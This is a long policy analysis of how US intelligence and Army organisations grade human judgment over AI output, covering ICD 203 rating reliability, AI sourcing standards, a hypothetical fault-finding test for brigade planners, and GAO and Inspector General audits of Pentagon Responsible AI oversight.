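### How evaluators grade a product

Each agency must review its products against the ICD 203 standards and train its analysts in them every year. ODNI runs its own reviews and reports the findings to Congress. Its grading guide is not public, but *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) describes it as a 26-page document. For most standards, evaluators rate a product as Poor (0), Fair (1), Good (2) or Excellent (3) and explain each rating in writing. Two raters assess a product and can agree on a joint rating, which a third then checks.

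In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether raters agree by having 15 people grade 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters all had or were studying for a higher degree in the humanities, and they received two hours of training on a slightly adapted version of the scale. Their agreement was 0.366 on the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. This means that only about 37 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between the reports, and the rest came from the raters and chance.

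| Raters whose scores are averaged | Intraclass correlation | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | Good |
| 6 | 0.768 | Excellent |
| 15 | 0.897 | Excellent |

Marcoci and colleagues concluded that reliable grading needs at least three raters. Three is a bare minimum, because the 95 percent interval for the reliability of three raters ran from 0.416 to 0.800. Dropping the standard on visual information, which raters applied very inconsistently, raised the reliability of three raters to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters.

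The raters were new to the scale, and the problems were simpler than real ones. The raters also worked alone, and the researchers averaged their scores, whereas ODNI's raters discuss each product. The study therefore cannot show how well ODNI's procedure works, and no later published study appears to have tested it on real products.

### Whether the grades measure good judgment

Agreement between raters does not show that they are measuring the right thing. Participants in the Melbourne study complained of "box-ticking". One felt that the scale rewarded reports for using headings and separating information, even when they did it badly. Another described a report that scored highly without addressing the question.

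Adding up the scores makes this worse. Eight of the nine standards carry up to three points each, so a product with terrible logic could score 0 for argument, get full marks elsewhere, and still total 21 out of 24. The scale has no instruction to add the scores, but van Gelder expects managers will always be tempted to do so.

Even the accuracy standard measures how plainly the analyst has committed to a judgment, not whether the judgment was right. Evaluators rate each judgment as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned".

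Defenders can reply that evaluators seldom know the truth when they grade a report, and that people can check a clear judgment later. If an agency collected 100 judgments that used the word "likely", between 55 and 80 of the predicted events should have happened. This reply is good only if someone counts the outcomes, and ICD 203 does not order agencies to do so. The National Intelligence University argues more modestly that the standards are necessary but not sufficient for good analysis, and that they "raise the floor" more than the ceiling.

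The two positions are compatible, and there is some evidence for the second. In a separate study that van Gelder describes, grades from the scale broadly matched the opinions of experts who assessed the reports by a different method. The experts belonged to his own research team, so the result needs independent confirmation.

The grades also come too late to stop a bad report from reaching its reader, though they can improve the next one. Rojas, who proposes a certification model for analysis, notes that ODNI spot-checks reports after publication and that they face no common test of rigour beforehand.

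### What the AI texts add

In 2020, the US intelligence agencies adopted the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, which commits them to "tempering technological guidance with the application of human judgment", especially where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights. The accompanying ethics framework calls for human judgment "at appropriate stages", which is as open-ended as DoD's "appropriate levels".

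ICS 206-01, a sourcing standard from December 2024, is much more useful to an analyst. Federal News Network reported that it covers citing AI-generated reporting and generative AI. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* explains that the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so the analyst must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. The model's version, the prompt and the tool's accuracy can matter, because the same model may answer differently when someone rewords the question. The standard was written for open-source and commercial information, and it is unclear how far it covers a model that summarises only classified reports.

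Two other texts require less of analysts. The US Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) on large AI models mainly concerns Americans' privacy. It encourages agencies to find ways to trace information about Americans to the model that produced it. ODNI's *ICD 505*, the AI directive of 17 January 2025, assigns governance and risk management duties to the agencies' chief AI officers and their council. ODNI amended the directive after President Trump took office but did not withdraw it.

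| Text | Source description | Uncertainty | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 and ICD 206 | Cite each source and describe its quality and age | Use a set term and explain the basis | Agencies and ODNI evaluate products |
| 2020 principles and framework | Document the AI system's purpose and limitations | Make the system explainable | Human judgment "at appropriate stages" |
| ICS 206-01 | Describe the AI tool as a source | Give the tool's accuracy and limits | None reported |
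| 2024 interim guidance | Make information about Americans traceable to the model | None | None for accuracy |

### What the rescission of Memorandum 25 changed

In June 2026, NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, "and associated guidance". On a plain reading, that guidance includes the risk-management framework issued with the memorandum. The framework had prohibited agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without a warning that made this clear to readers, a testable rule that apparently no longer applies.

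Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from governance first to speed first. The privacy group EPIC is more critical, titling its piece *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But the analytic and sourcing directives predate Memorandum 25 and do not depend on it, so an analyst who pastes an unsourced AI sentence into a report still violates them. The interim guidance is in a weaker position because it repeatedly requires agencies to comply with the framework that the president appears to have rescinded.

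The White House ordered a replacement policy on AI governance within 90 days and a curriculum to teach personnel about AI's capabilities and limitations within 120. It is unclear whether officials have finished either one. Whatever they produce, a separate law, *Title 50, §3334m* of the US Code, still requires ODNI to set policies on testing and documenting AI models.

### Marking one AI-written sentence

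Suppose a language model writes, "Enemy engineers cannot reopen the bridge in under 36 hours," in an intelligence report without giving a source. On a plain reading of the standards, an evaluator would probably rate the sentence Poor on all three points below.

| Standard | What is wrong | What the analyst should add |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | No source or date | The week-old report, and the model that summarised it |
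| Uncertainty | "Cannot" means a probability of zero | A term from the table, with the reason for choosing it |
| Alternatives | Only one repair time | What would happen if the enemy had brought up more engineers |

Citing only the model would not be enough. ICD 206 directs analysts to the most original suitable source, which here is the report. After checking it, the analyst might write:

> Enemy engineers are unlikely to reopen the bridge within 36 hours. This judgment depends on one report, now seven days old, and assumes that no bridging unit has reached the river since. If one has, the bridge could reopen in about 12 hours. Bridging trucks on the river road would suggest that a unit has arrived. We have low confidence in the judgment because nobody has observed the far bank this week.

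The commander learns much more from this version because "unlikely" means a probability of 20 to 45 percent. The enemy may therefore have almost an even chance of reopening the bridge in time, a risk concealed by the word "cannot."

But a language model could also write the second version. If asked to make its sentence comply with ICD 203, it could add a probability, an assumption and a warning sign, even though nobody had estimated the probability or looked for trucks. Evaluators using a checklist would give it a higher score. When people wrote every report, careful wording was at least some evidence of careful thought, but it is much weaker evidence now that AI can write them. An evaluator would need to read the report and ask the analyst why the answer was "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely".

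### What military staffs could borrow

ICD 203 covers military intelligence organisations that belong to the intelligence community, so some soldiers already work under these standards on paper. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* argued that Army intelligence had nevertheless failed to adopt them, largely because of a mistaken belief that they suit only strategic analysis. The directive allows for short deadlines by tying each standard to a product's purpose and timeline.

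The probability table would be the easiest part to borrow. It fits on a card, and a headquarters could require both its officers and its AI tools to use its terms. The rules on dating sources and stating key assumptions would take longer to follow, but a staff could apply them only to the two or three estimates on which a plan depends.

A brigade could also check accuracy better than most national agencies can, because it may learn within days when a bridge reopened, whereas a judgment about another country's nuclear programme may take years to prove right or wrong. If the brigade's staff recorded 40 judgments as "unlikely" over several exercises, between 8 and 18 of the events should have occurred. A much higher number would show that the staff was underestimating danger.

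Grading by several people would have to wait until after the exercise. Three raters spending 20 minutes on each of ten estimates would need ten staff hours in total, which a brigade with only eight hours to plan could hardly spare. ICD 206 also allows for delay. During urgent unit-level operations, analysts can send out a product without full sourcing and add the sources within 30 days, but that deadline would fall long after the brigade's attempt to cross the river.

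The products also differ. Intelligence analysts must not let a preference for a policy influence their judgments, while a planning staff exists partly to recommend a course of action. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* criticizes ICD 203 for listing relevance to the decision-maker only fifth among its nine tradecraft standards, and a commander would probably put it first. An evaluator could give the repair estimate full marks for sourcing, uncertainty and alternatives, but those marks would not help a commander decide whether to accept a 20 to 45 percent chance of meeting enemy armour on the road.

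## Writing human judgment as a trainable task

Intelligence evaluators grade a finished report, often after someone has acted on it. The US Army also grades people while they work. It uses one format for tasks as different as treating an open chest wound and serving on a battalion staff, and the same format could cover checking an AI tool's output.

### Task, conditions and standards

The task is the action, the conditions are the circumstances in which someone performs it, and the standard is how well they must perform it. The Army's newest text on this format is Training Circular 7-0.4. The Army organisation responsible for a subject, called the proponent, develops, approves and publishes a training and evaluation outline for each task, according to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes fourth TC in series* (2025), which announced the circular. The outline breaks the task into performance steps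 and gives an evaluator measures for marking them. Evaluators should use the standards in these outlines, according to the U.S. Army's *ADP 7-0 Training now available* (2024).

The evaluator marks a step GO if the soldier or unit performed it correctly and NO GO if not. Some steps are critical, and some are for leaders to perform. The outline doesn't specify how to carry out a step, so the evaluator may need doctrine, the unit's own procedures and experience to decide whether the unit succeeded (U.S. Army, *Training fact sheet*, 2024).

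For a task that a whole unit performs, the evaluator also gives an overall rating. The U.S. Army's *FM 7-0 Training* (2021) defines three ratings: trained (no significant shortcomings), practiced (able to do the basics, with shortcomings) and untrained (unable to do the task). The fact sheet describes this rating as the evaluator's opinion, and the commander makes the final assessment, so even this very concrete format depends on someone's judgment. In an invented example in the manual, a captain wants her company to move from practiced to trained at occupying an assembly area. After the exercise, she reads the outlines that evaluators from another company filled in, hears from her platoon leaders, considers what she saw herself, and decides that the company is trained.

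The U.S. Army's *Soldier's Manual of Common Tasks* (2008) sets a stricter rule for individual tasks. A task's standard can specify accuracy, completeness, speed or the number of errors. A soldier who fails any required measure gets a NO GO for the whole task, then retrains and tries again.

### An existing task that grades judgment

The 2008 manual includes a task called "Resolve an Ethical Problem", which soldiers were to practise every year. It is unclear whether the task is still in force. The soldier receives several reference publications and a situation that calls for an ethical decision. The standard is to implement a solution "based upon sound reasoning and judgment". The soldier must define the problem, identify the laws, regulations and values that apply, develop acceptable solutions, and implement the best one. The evaluator writes the scenario and marks each step GO or NO GO.

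The step on laws and regulations is easy to grade, because the evaluator can list the relevant ones beforehand and see which ones the soldier misses. The last step requires the soldier to have chosen a solution "which reflected sound judgment and analysis", and the manual has no answer key for that, so two evaluators could mark the same answer differently. The Army is evidently willing to pass or fail people on judgment, but "sound" is no more definite than "appropriate", even as a grading criterion.

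Army researchers have also worked on measuring how officers think. *Metrics for Assessing Cognitive Skills in the Maneuver Captains Career Course* (Leibrecht, Tucker and colleagues, 2009) is about captains on a course for infantry and armour officers.

### Published training on AI output

No armed force appears to have published a task in this format for using or checking AI output. The Army keeps its outlines in several online databases, so one may exist that outsiders can't find.

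Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, wants the Army to draw a "competence line". Leaders would decide which tasks to give to machines, which to share between people and machines, and which tasks soldiers must be able to do without help. They would also identify where human judgment has to guard against flawed AI output, and train and assess soldiers on that judgment. A commander who agreed with this proposal would still have to write the training task.

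The Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth has begun teaching the subject. DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* (2026) describes a 48-hour elective completed by 130 students, nearly two-thirds of whom had little or no experience using AI in operations. An instructor compared AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart and fix when it malfunctions. The students learned how language models work and then built AI agents for their next units. Knowing how a model produces text should make an officer less surprised when it invents a number. But an officer can build a useful agent and still miss its mistakes, and the account doesn't mention any exercise that grades officers on catching them.

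Army Cyber Command trains its AI agents for particular jobs under standards comparable to those for people, and the agents need approval before they are used on a mission, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions*. Personnel review the agents' work and send an agent for more training after an error. The command has not published a standard for how many errors reviewers must catch.

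An experiment by Army students could supply a model for test questions. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) reports that their group had no intelligence officer, so they tried using AI to choose the enemy's most likely course of action from five possibilities. An instructor could give students the AI's choice and ask whether to accept it. A useful test would need many such questions, because a student has a 50% chance of guessing any one correctly.

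### A possible task for the brigade's planner

The task below is hypothetical, and no armed force has approved it. It covers the planner in the bridge case, not the commander.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Assess an AI-generated course of action |
| Conditions | The planner has a course of action from an AI tool, a list of the 20 estimates it depends on, the division's order and all the source documents. Six estimates contain planted faults, but the planner doesn't know how many. The time limit is 100 minutes. |
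| Standard | Find at least five of the six faults and wrongly reject at most two of the 14 sound estimates |
| Performance steps | Compare each estimate with its source. Check the source's date and look for newer documents that contradict it. Check the estimate against the division's order and the other estimates. Accept or reject it, with a written reason for each rejection. |
| Evaluation | The evaluator compares the planner's list with an answer key |

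The 36-hour repair time could be one of the faults. The planner's folder would contain the week-old report and a drone photograph from yesterday that shows bridging trucks at the river. Without the photograph, two good officers could disagree about whether the estimate was wrong or merely uncertain, and the planner could dispute the answer key. The other five faults should be of different kinds:

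- a number that does not appear in the source;
- a distance in miles that the tool treated as kilometres;
- a river depth taken from a report on another bridge;
- a supply estimate that counts the same trucks twice;
- an estimate that destroying the bridge's piers would not delay the division.

The planner would get credit only for giving the right reason. Rejecting "36 hours" because it feels too long would not count as finding the fault.

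The source documents matter as much as the time limit. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the signs of a problem are available to the person in time from whether the person notices them. If an instructor withheld the documents, a planner might fail because the signs were not available.

The instructor should also treat the six faults as one measure. If each were a separate measure, anyone who missed one fault would fail under the Army's rule for individual tasks. A planner who normally finds 90 percent of faults would find all six only 53 percent of the time. Allowing one miss is consistent with the 2008 manual, which lets a standard specify a number of errors.

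### How often strong and weak planners would pass

Suppose that finding one fault does not change a planner's chance of finding another. A planner who finds 90 percent of faults has a 53.1 percent chance of finding all six (0.9 multiplied by itself six times) and a 35.4 percent chance of finding exactly five. The planner's total chance of meeting the first part of the standard is therefore 89 percent. The table compares this planner with a weaker one, and the six-fault test with one twice as long.

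| Share of faults the planner normally finds | Finds at least 5 of 6 | Finds at least 10 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 8% |
| 90% | 89% | 89% |

A planner can also fail by rejecting too many sound estimates. A planner who wrongly rejects 10 percent of them would stay within the limit of two in 14 about 84 percent of the time. At that rate of wrong rejections, the strong planner would meet both parts 75 percent of the time, and a planner who finds 60 percent of faults would pass one test in five.

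Allowing a second attempt, as the Army does for individual tasks, would raise the strong planner's chance of passing to 94 percent and the weak planner's from 20 to 35 percent, even if neither learned anything between attempts.

A longer test would identify weak planners more reliably. With 12 faults, 28 sound estimates and a limit of four wrong rejections, the strong planner would pass 76 percent of the time and the weak one only 7 percent. At five minutes per item, though, the test would take three hours and 20 minutes instead of 100 minutes, and testing ten planners would take 33 staff hours instead of 17. If writing and checking each item took another three hours, preparation would take 120 hours rather than 60, and instructors would have to replace items as officers told each other the answers. The short test is probably good enough for routine training, but the long one makes more sense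 for certifying a planner whose work nobody else will check.

Real faults are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the six faults were three pairs, such as two old reports, two wrong units and two wrong places, and a planner who spotted one of a pair always spotted the other. The planner would then need to spot all three pairs to find at least five faults, and the strong planner's chance of meeting the first part would fall from 89 to 73 percent.

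Some faults are also harder to notice than others. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts noticed planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts detected 29 percent of errors when a rating was off by two points, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four. Two tests with six faults each and the same pass mark could therefore differ greatly in difficulty, so instructors would need to try out the items on a few planners first.

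### Judgment without an answer key

Some officers would object that judgment matters most in cases no checklist covers. The hypothetical standard partly avoids this problem because it measures what the planner finds. A planner who worked through the estimates in a different order, or went straight to the suspicious ones, could still pass.

Finding faults is only part of judgment, however. The commander's decision whether to attack when the bridge might reopen early has no answer key, and the outcome would be a poor substitute for one.

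An evaluator could still check how the commander prepared for the decision. The commander might have to ask how old the repair estimate is, identify what would have to happen for the plan to fail, and explain why the brigade will or won't keep a reserve near the crossing. An evaluator can observe each of these acts and mark it GO or NO GO. Grading the quality of the explanation would require several raters, as grading intelligence reports does. The Army could leave the choice itself ungraded, which seems better than pretending that one answer was correct.

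### Training planners to hunt for faults

Planners who expect planted faults may start to see faults that aren't there. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well a person can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones and how much evidence they require before accepting an output. Bad training could make planners more suspicious without making them any better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

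The limit on wrong rejections is meant to catch planners who find more faults only by becoming more suspicious. A planner might find 60 percent of faults and wrongly reject 10 percent of sound estimates. In the simplest version of the theory, if this planner became suspicious enough to find 90 percent of faults with no gain in ability, wrong rejections would rise to 40 percent. The planner would then meet the requirement for finding faults 89 percent of the time but stay within the limit on wrong rejections only 4 percent of the time.

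The test would still differ from ordinary work, because 30 percent of its estimates are faulty. If a real tool made one error in 20 estimates, the strong planner would catch four or five faults in every 100 estimates and wrongly reject nine or ten sound ones, so about two out of three rejections would be mistakes. A headquarters might accept that if rechecking an estimate took ten minutes, but not if it meant sending a drone each time.

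Instructors could reduce this difference by planting unannounced faults in routine exercises at a realistic rate. That would take much longer. At one fault in 20 estimates, a planner would need to check 120 estimates to encounter six faults, which would take ten hours at five minutes per estimate.

### Keeping the test current when the model changes

A new model can make a test outdated because it may make different mistakes from the ones planners trained on. The Army Research Laboratory built COA-GPT, its experimental planning tool, so that researchers could swap components without rebuilding the whole system. DoD also plans to replace its commercial models often.

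A pass on the old test would still have some value, because checking a figure against its source is the same task whichever model produced the figure.

The Army could keep the outline fixed and store the test items separately. Whenever the model changed, a central team could run the new one on existing scenarios, record its mistakes and use them to replace the old faults. At three hours per item, replacing six faults would take 18 hours. That is little work if the whole Army shares the items, but a lot if every brigade has to write its own. Using real mistakes would also keep planners from learning only the kinds of fault that instructors tend to invent.

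### Who would set the acceptable level of error

The pass mark of five out of six is arbitrary. To choose one properly, the Army would have to decide how many missed faulty estimates it will accept. Suppose a plan depends on 20 estimates and the tool gets one in 20 wrong. A planner who finds 90 percent of faults would miss at least one in about 10 percent of plans. For a planner who finds 60 percent, that rises to about a third of plans. DoD has not published an acceptable rate.

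The right balance between missed faults and wrong rejections also depends on the tool and the planner. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models a person who answers first, sees the AI's advice and then decides whether to switch. The person ends up right in three situations: both were right, the person was right and rejected wrong advice, or the person was wrong and accepted right advice. If p is how often the person is right alone, a is how often the AI is right, H is the share of right advice the person accepts and F is the share of wrong advice they accept, then:

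share of final answers that are right = p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × a × H

The table applies the formula to two invented planners with the same ability to tell right advice from wrong. One accepts 90 percent of right advice and 40 percent of wrong advice. The other is more cautious and accepts 60 percent of right advice and 10 percent of wrong advice.

| Accuracy before seeing the other's answer | Planner who accepts readily | Cautious planner |
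|---|---|---|
| Planner 70%, tool 80% | 86% right | 83% right |
| Planner 90%, tool 60% | 81% right | 90% right |

Accepting advice readily works better with the good tool and caution works better with the poor one, so a single limit on wrong rejections can't suit every tool. The formula also counts every error equally, although a wrong repair time could lead to far more deaths than a wrong fuel estimate. Someone would have to decide how much more weight to give the repair-time error.

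Under the Army's current system, a proponent would publish the standard. The Army would first have to choose between whoever is responsible for planning and, because many of the estimates concern the enemy, the intelligence branch. Planning and intelligence both now come under the Transformation and Training Command. AUSA's *Aviation Soldiers Begin Training on New Stalker Drone*, a news page from an association that supports the Army, reports that the Army formed this command in October 2025 by merging its training command with the one that developed future forces. The laboratory that develops COA-GPT works under the same command. This shared command could make it easier to update tests when a tool changes, but it also gives the command a reason to avoid a pass mark that would slow the tool's adoption.

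A proponent can judge what trained planners can achieve. But the Army's senior leaders must decide how much extra danger soldiers should face from faulty estimates, or DoD must if all the services are to use the same level. The AI curriculum that the White House ordered in June could include such a test, but its developers would need the same decision before they could set a pass mark.

A brigade commander doesn't have to wait for them. Under the U.S. Army's training manual, a unit is trained when it reaches the proficiencies its commander specifies, so the commander could require the staff to find five faults out of six. Another commander might require only four. A planner who finds 60 percent of faults would meet the first standard 23 percent of the time and the second 54 percent.

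## What audits found about practice

Most public evidence of practice across DoD comes from audits of its AI work by GAO and the department's own Inspector General. GAO's report of 14 October 2026 deals most directly with the Responsible AI guidance.

### Ten projects in the GAO survey

A Senate committee had asked GAO to review how DoD was carrying out and overseeing that guidance. GAO read documents, interviewed officials and surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit, lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

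According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), officials answered the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025. The survey ended almost five months before Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy prioritized speed, so the answers cannot reflect the strategy's effects.

Oversight was fairly common in the guidance. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. At least two therefore had a body, or plans for one, but no activities for it to carry out. The answers about the projects were less reassuring.

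| Subject | Answers | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four respondents reported none | Whether those projects had requirements for users under another name |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know | What the monitoring would measure |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not | Whether the four had looked for any |

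Press accounts differ slightly on the first row. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a story from the American broadcaster NPR, says four officials reported that their projects' requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". EconoTimes says they reported that no requirements matched the tenets. This is a stronger claim, because NPR's wording could also describe a project where some requirements matched and others didn't.

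Requirements determine what a contractor builds and what testers look for. If the requirements for a target-recognition program cover only its speed and accuracy, the program could reach an operator before anyone has tested whether operators notice its mistakes. But a project team might never connect its requirements to the tenets and still require that operators reject false targets. Another team could copy "warfighter trust" into its requirements, report that they match the tenets, and test nothing. The survey answer gives some evidence of how a team works, but an auditor would need to read the requirements to know.

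The three officials who did not know about monitoring may have expected another office to handle it. But someone has to plan for it before deployment, because a program that recognises tanks well in summer may do badly in snow, and its operators may not learn why until later.

The six project teams that had found risks were doing what the guidance asks. The other four are more of a concern, because any useful AI system can fail in some way. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were still in early stages, which may partly explain why those four had found no risks.

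According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said in a written response that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A brigade would normally use a classified network to plan an attack, so the team building its planning tool might have to work without the department's aids for finding flaws such as a hidden date. The Air Force said in its written response that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A tester can still measure how often such a model makes mistakes but will have more trouble predicting where it will make them.

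### How far ten answers can go

GAO cautioned that its findings do not represent the whole department. CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher, so the ten uses GAO surveyed were less than 3 percent of the total. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 percent.

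The officials were also describing their own projects, which gave them a reason to report progress. The nine reports of oversight bodies therefore deserve more doubt than the four reports of no matching requirements. Officials have little to gain by reporting a gap that doesn't exist, though one who misunderstood the question might do so.

### The people behind the guidance

The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and project teams treat them as non-binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", Czyz told NPR, explaining that the department had signalled teams should follow the tenets but had not made them an instruction. Teams therefore depend more on the CDAO to advise and persuade them, but it had few people to do so.

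A 2023 memo authorised ten positions for Responsible AI, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three. The services and agencies do most of the work on the 378 reported uses, and the Responsible AI staff were never meant to supervise them all. But the officials GAO surveyed said that better access to people who know the guidance would help them apply it.

Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that the shortage could make it harder to teach the force about AI (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). In his view, exercising appropriate levels of human judgment requires a robust understanding of a system's operating boundaries, which comes from development, testing and training. That is a reasonable reading of the phrase, but GAO did not measure whether users had this understanding.

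The department's Responsible AI Working Council, its forum for sharing methods and settling problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four organisations told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight system and had difficulty finding out how others had built theirs.

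According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the council could resolve problems such as uneven readings of the guidance. This is important because words such as "appropriate" can be read in different ways. For example, if the Navy decides that an operator needs an hour of practice with bad outputs and the Army decides that a warning on the screen is enough, both can claim to follow the same tenet. The council was the body best placed to settle such differences, but it did not meet for about nine months.

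The implementation plan was also well behind. In April 2026, nearly four years after DoD issued it, CDAO records showed that 29 of its 64 lines of effort were incomplete. That count is a rough guide at best because it weights every effort equally. Naming or hiring people to lead Responsible AI work, one of the first efforts the services and agencies completed, was a sensible start, but it counts as much as an effort that produces a working test.

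### DoD's response

GAO recommended that the CDAO deal with the staffing problem and give the council a charter that defines its responsibilities and sets a schedule of meetings. DoD agreed to both recommendations by email but set no completion date. It had carried out neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after GAO published the report.

The charter should be easy to write, and an inspector could later check the promised schedule against the minutes. Staffing will be harder. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured after it began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. DoD's agreement to "address" the shortage doesn't commit it to hiring anyone. It could still meet the recommendation by lending staff from elsewhere or giving some of the work to the services.

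### What happened to earlier recommendations

GAO had pointed out unclear responsibilities before. HS Today's *GAO Tells DOD to Improve AI Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance* describes a 2022 audit that made seven recommendations, including that DoD define the roles of organisations that work together on AI. DoD accepted all seven. In March 2024 it met one by creating a yearly process for deciding whether to revise its AI strategy. The recommendation on roles was still open in May 2026.

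In 2023, GAO found that DoD had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, according to HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*. Airforce Technology's *US DoD must have guidance for AI acquisition process* reports that GAO drew on the experience of 13 private companies and recommended department-wide guidance first, then guidance from each military department. During a later review of AI purchases across the government, officials from DoD and three other agencies told GAO that their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned. If a program office discovered that a supplier's display hid the age of its data, those policies would not require it to record the problem for the next buyer.

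GAO has also pressed DoD to define and identify its AI workforce. DoD partially agreed to set a timeline and planned to assign codes to AI work roles by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. It also said GAO had confused work roles with occupational series, the government's broader job categories. DefenseScoop reported that GAO rejected this and said it had based its analysis on government guidance. As of September 2025, DoD had provided no further update.

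Codes for specialists would help the CDAO find people who can build and test AI, but they might not cover a brigade planner who uses a language model for an hour a day. DoD could carry out the recommendation and still not know who relies on AI output or what training they have had.

In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering DoD to carry out its earlier recommendations on roles and the workforce.

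### The Inspector General's evaluations

The DoD Office of Inspector General set out to examine both the CDAO's policymaking and the AI products it bought and developed. During the work, the evaluators decided that the policy problems needed attention first and left the products for a possible later evaluation. The published report, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024), therefore doesn't cover how well any product worked.

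The evaluators found that the CDAO was late with the documents meant to define its role. The deputy secretary had ordered a chartering directive by 1 June 2022, but two years later the directive and its accompanying instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of policy publication staff. Both the CDAO and the chief information officer's staff told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion about the CDAO's role.

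This delay matters for human judgment because, under Directive 3000.09, the CDAO shares responsibility for writing "concrete, testable requirements" for the AI ethical principles. The evaluators did not examine whether the late charter delayed that work. But a program manager who wanted to know what "appropriate levels of judgment and care" meant for a particular system could reasonably have been unsure whom to ask.

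GAO's October report cites the chartering directive, so it has since been issued. In June 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General opened its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) to check recommendations still open from five evaluations, including the one discussed here.

Another of the five examined how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven. The Inspector General completed it in February 2026 and classified the report. The follow-up covers open recommendations from that report, so the evaluators evidently wanted changes. The public cannot tell whether the recommendations concerned analysts' judgment, the software or a routine matter such as record-keeping. The report could contain the most relevant findings of any audit so far.

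The table shows the latest published status of the main recommendations.

| Audit | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2022 | Define roles for collaboration on AI | Open in May 2026 |
| GAO, on the workforce | Assign responsibility and a timeline for identifying AI workers | Open in May 2026 |
| Inspector General, 2024 | Complete a plan for carrying out the 2023 AI strategy | Closed in November 2024 |
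| Inspector General, 2024 | Publish the CDAO's directive and instruction | Directive published; follow-up began in June 2026 |
| GAO, 2026 | Charter the working council and address staffing | Accepted; open in October 2026 |

### What the auditors measured

None of the unclassified audits appears to have involved watching an operator use an AI system. GAO worked from surveys, interviews, laws and strategy documents, and the Inspector General analysed policy papers and spoke to the officials drafting them. These methods suited the auditors' questions. For example, an auditor can check whether a council met by looking at its calendar, without visiting a targeting cell.

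The findings therefore support firm conclusions about the department's offices but only weak ones about its users. A headquarters could have excellent planners despite the vacancies at the CDAO because a good chief of staff had taught them to check dates, and planners might never open a source even if the CDAO were fully staffed. The vacancies make good practice less likely to spread between units, but the audits did not measure how common it is.

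Auditors could check users by ordinary sampling. Suppose a planning tool logged each time someone opened a source, and an auditor drew 59 accepted estimates at random from a large log. If the planners had opened the source for all 59, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that they skipped it for fewer than one in 20 of the accepted estimates in the log. This would show only that they had opened the reports. To find out whether they had noticed an outdated one, the auditor would have to interview them or insert faulty estimates into an exercise.

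Auditors would need access to the logs and probably a security clearance, and the tool would have to record the right events. A unit in combat could fairly object to the interruption. Starting with training exercises would be easier, since trainers already observe the staff and can know which estimates are wrong.

### Incident investigations as a check

Investigators of accidents and mistaken strikes usually examine operators' actions much more closely than auditors do. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, US Navy investigators compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's accounts. The data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship. A survey of the ship's officers the week before would hardly have predicted that error, and a review of the ship's procedures might have found nothing wrong.

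The February strike on a school in Minab needs this kind of investigation. The published claims about AI's role are too thin to establish what the people overseeing the software did. An investigator would need to know whether their display showed the age of the data, whether they could get a newer image, and how long they had to decide. If the display did not show the date, better training might not have helped. If it did and an officer approved the target after a few seconds, the investigator should also ask how many other targets were waiting.

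An investigation can explain one failure in detail but can't show how often such failures happen. Investigations also tend to follow only bad outcomes. If a brigade relied on a week-old report that a bridge was closed, and the bridge was still closed, nobody would have a reason to ask who had checked the report's date.

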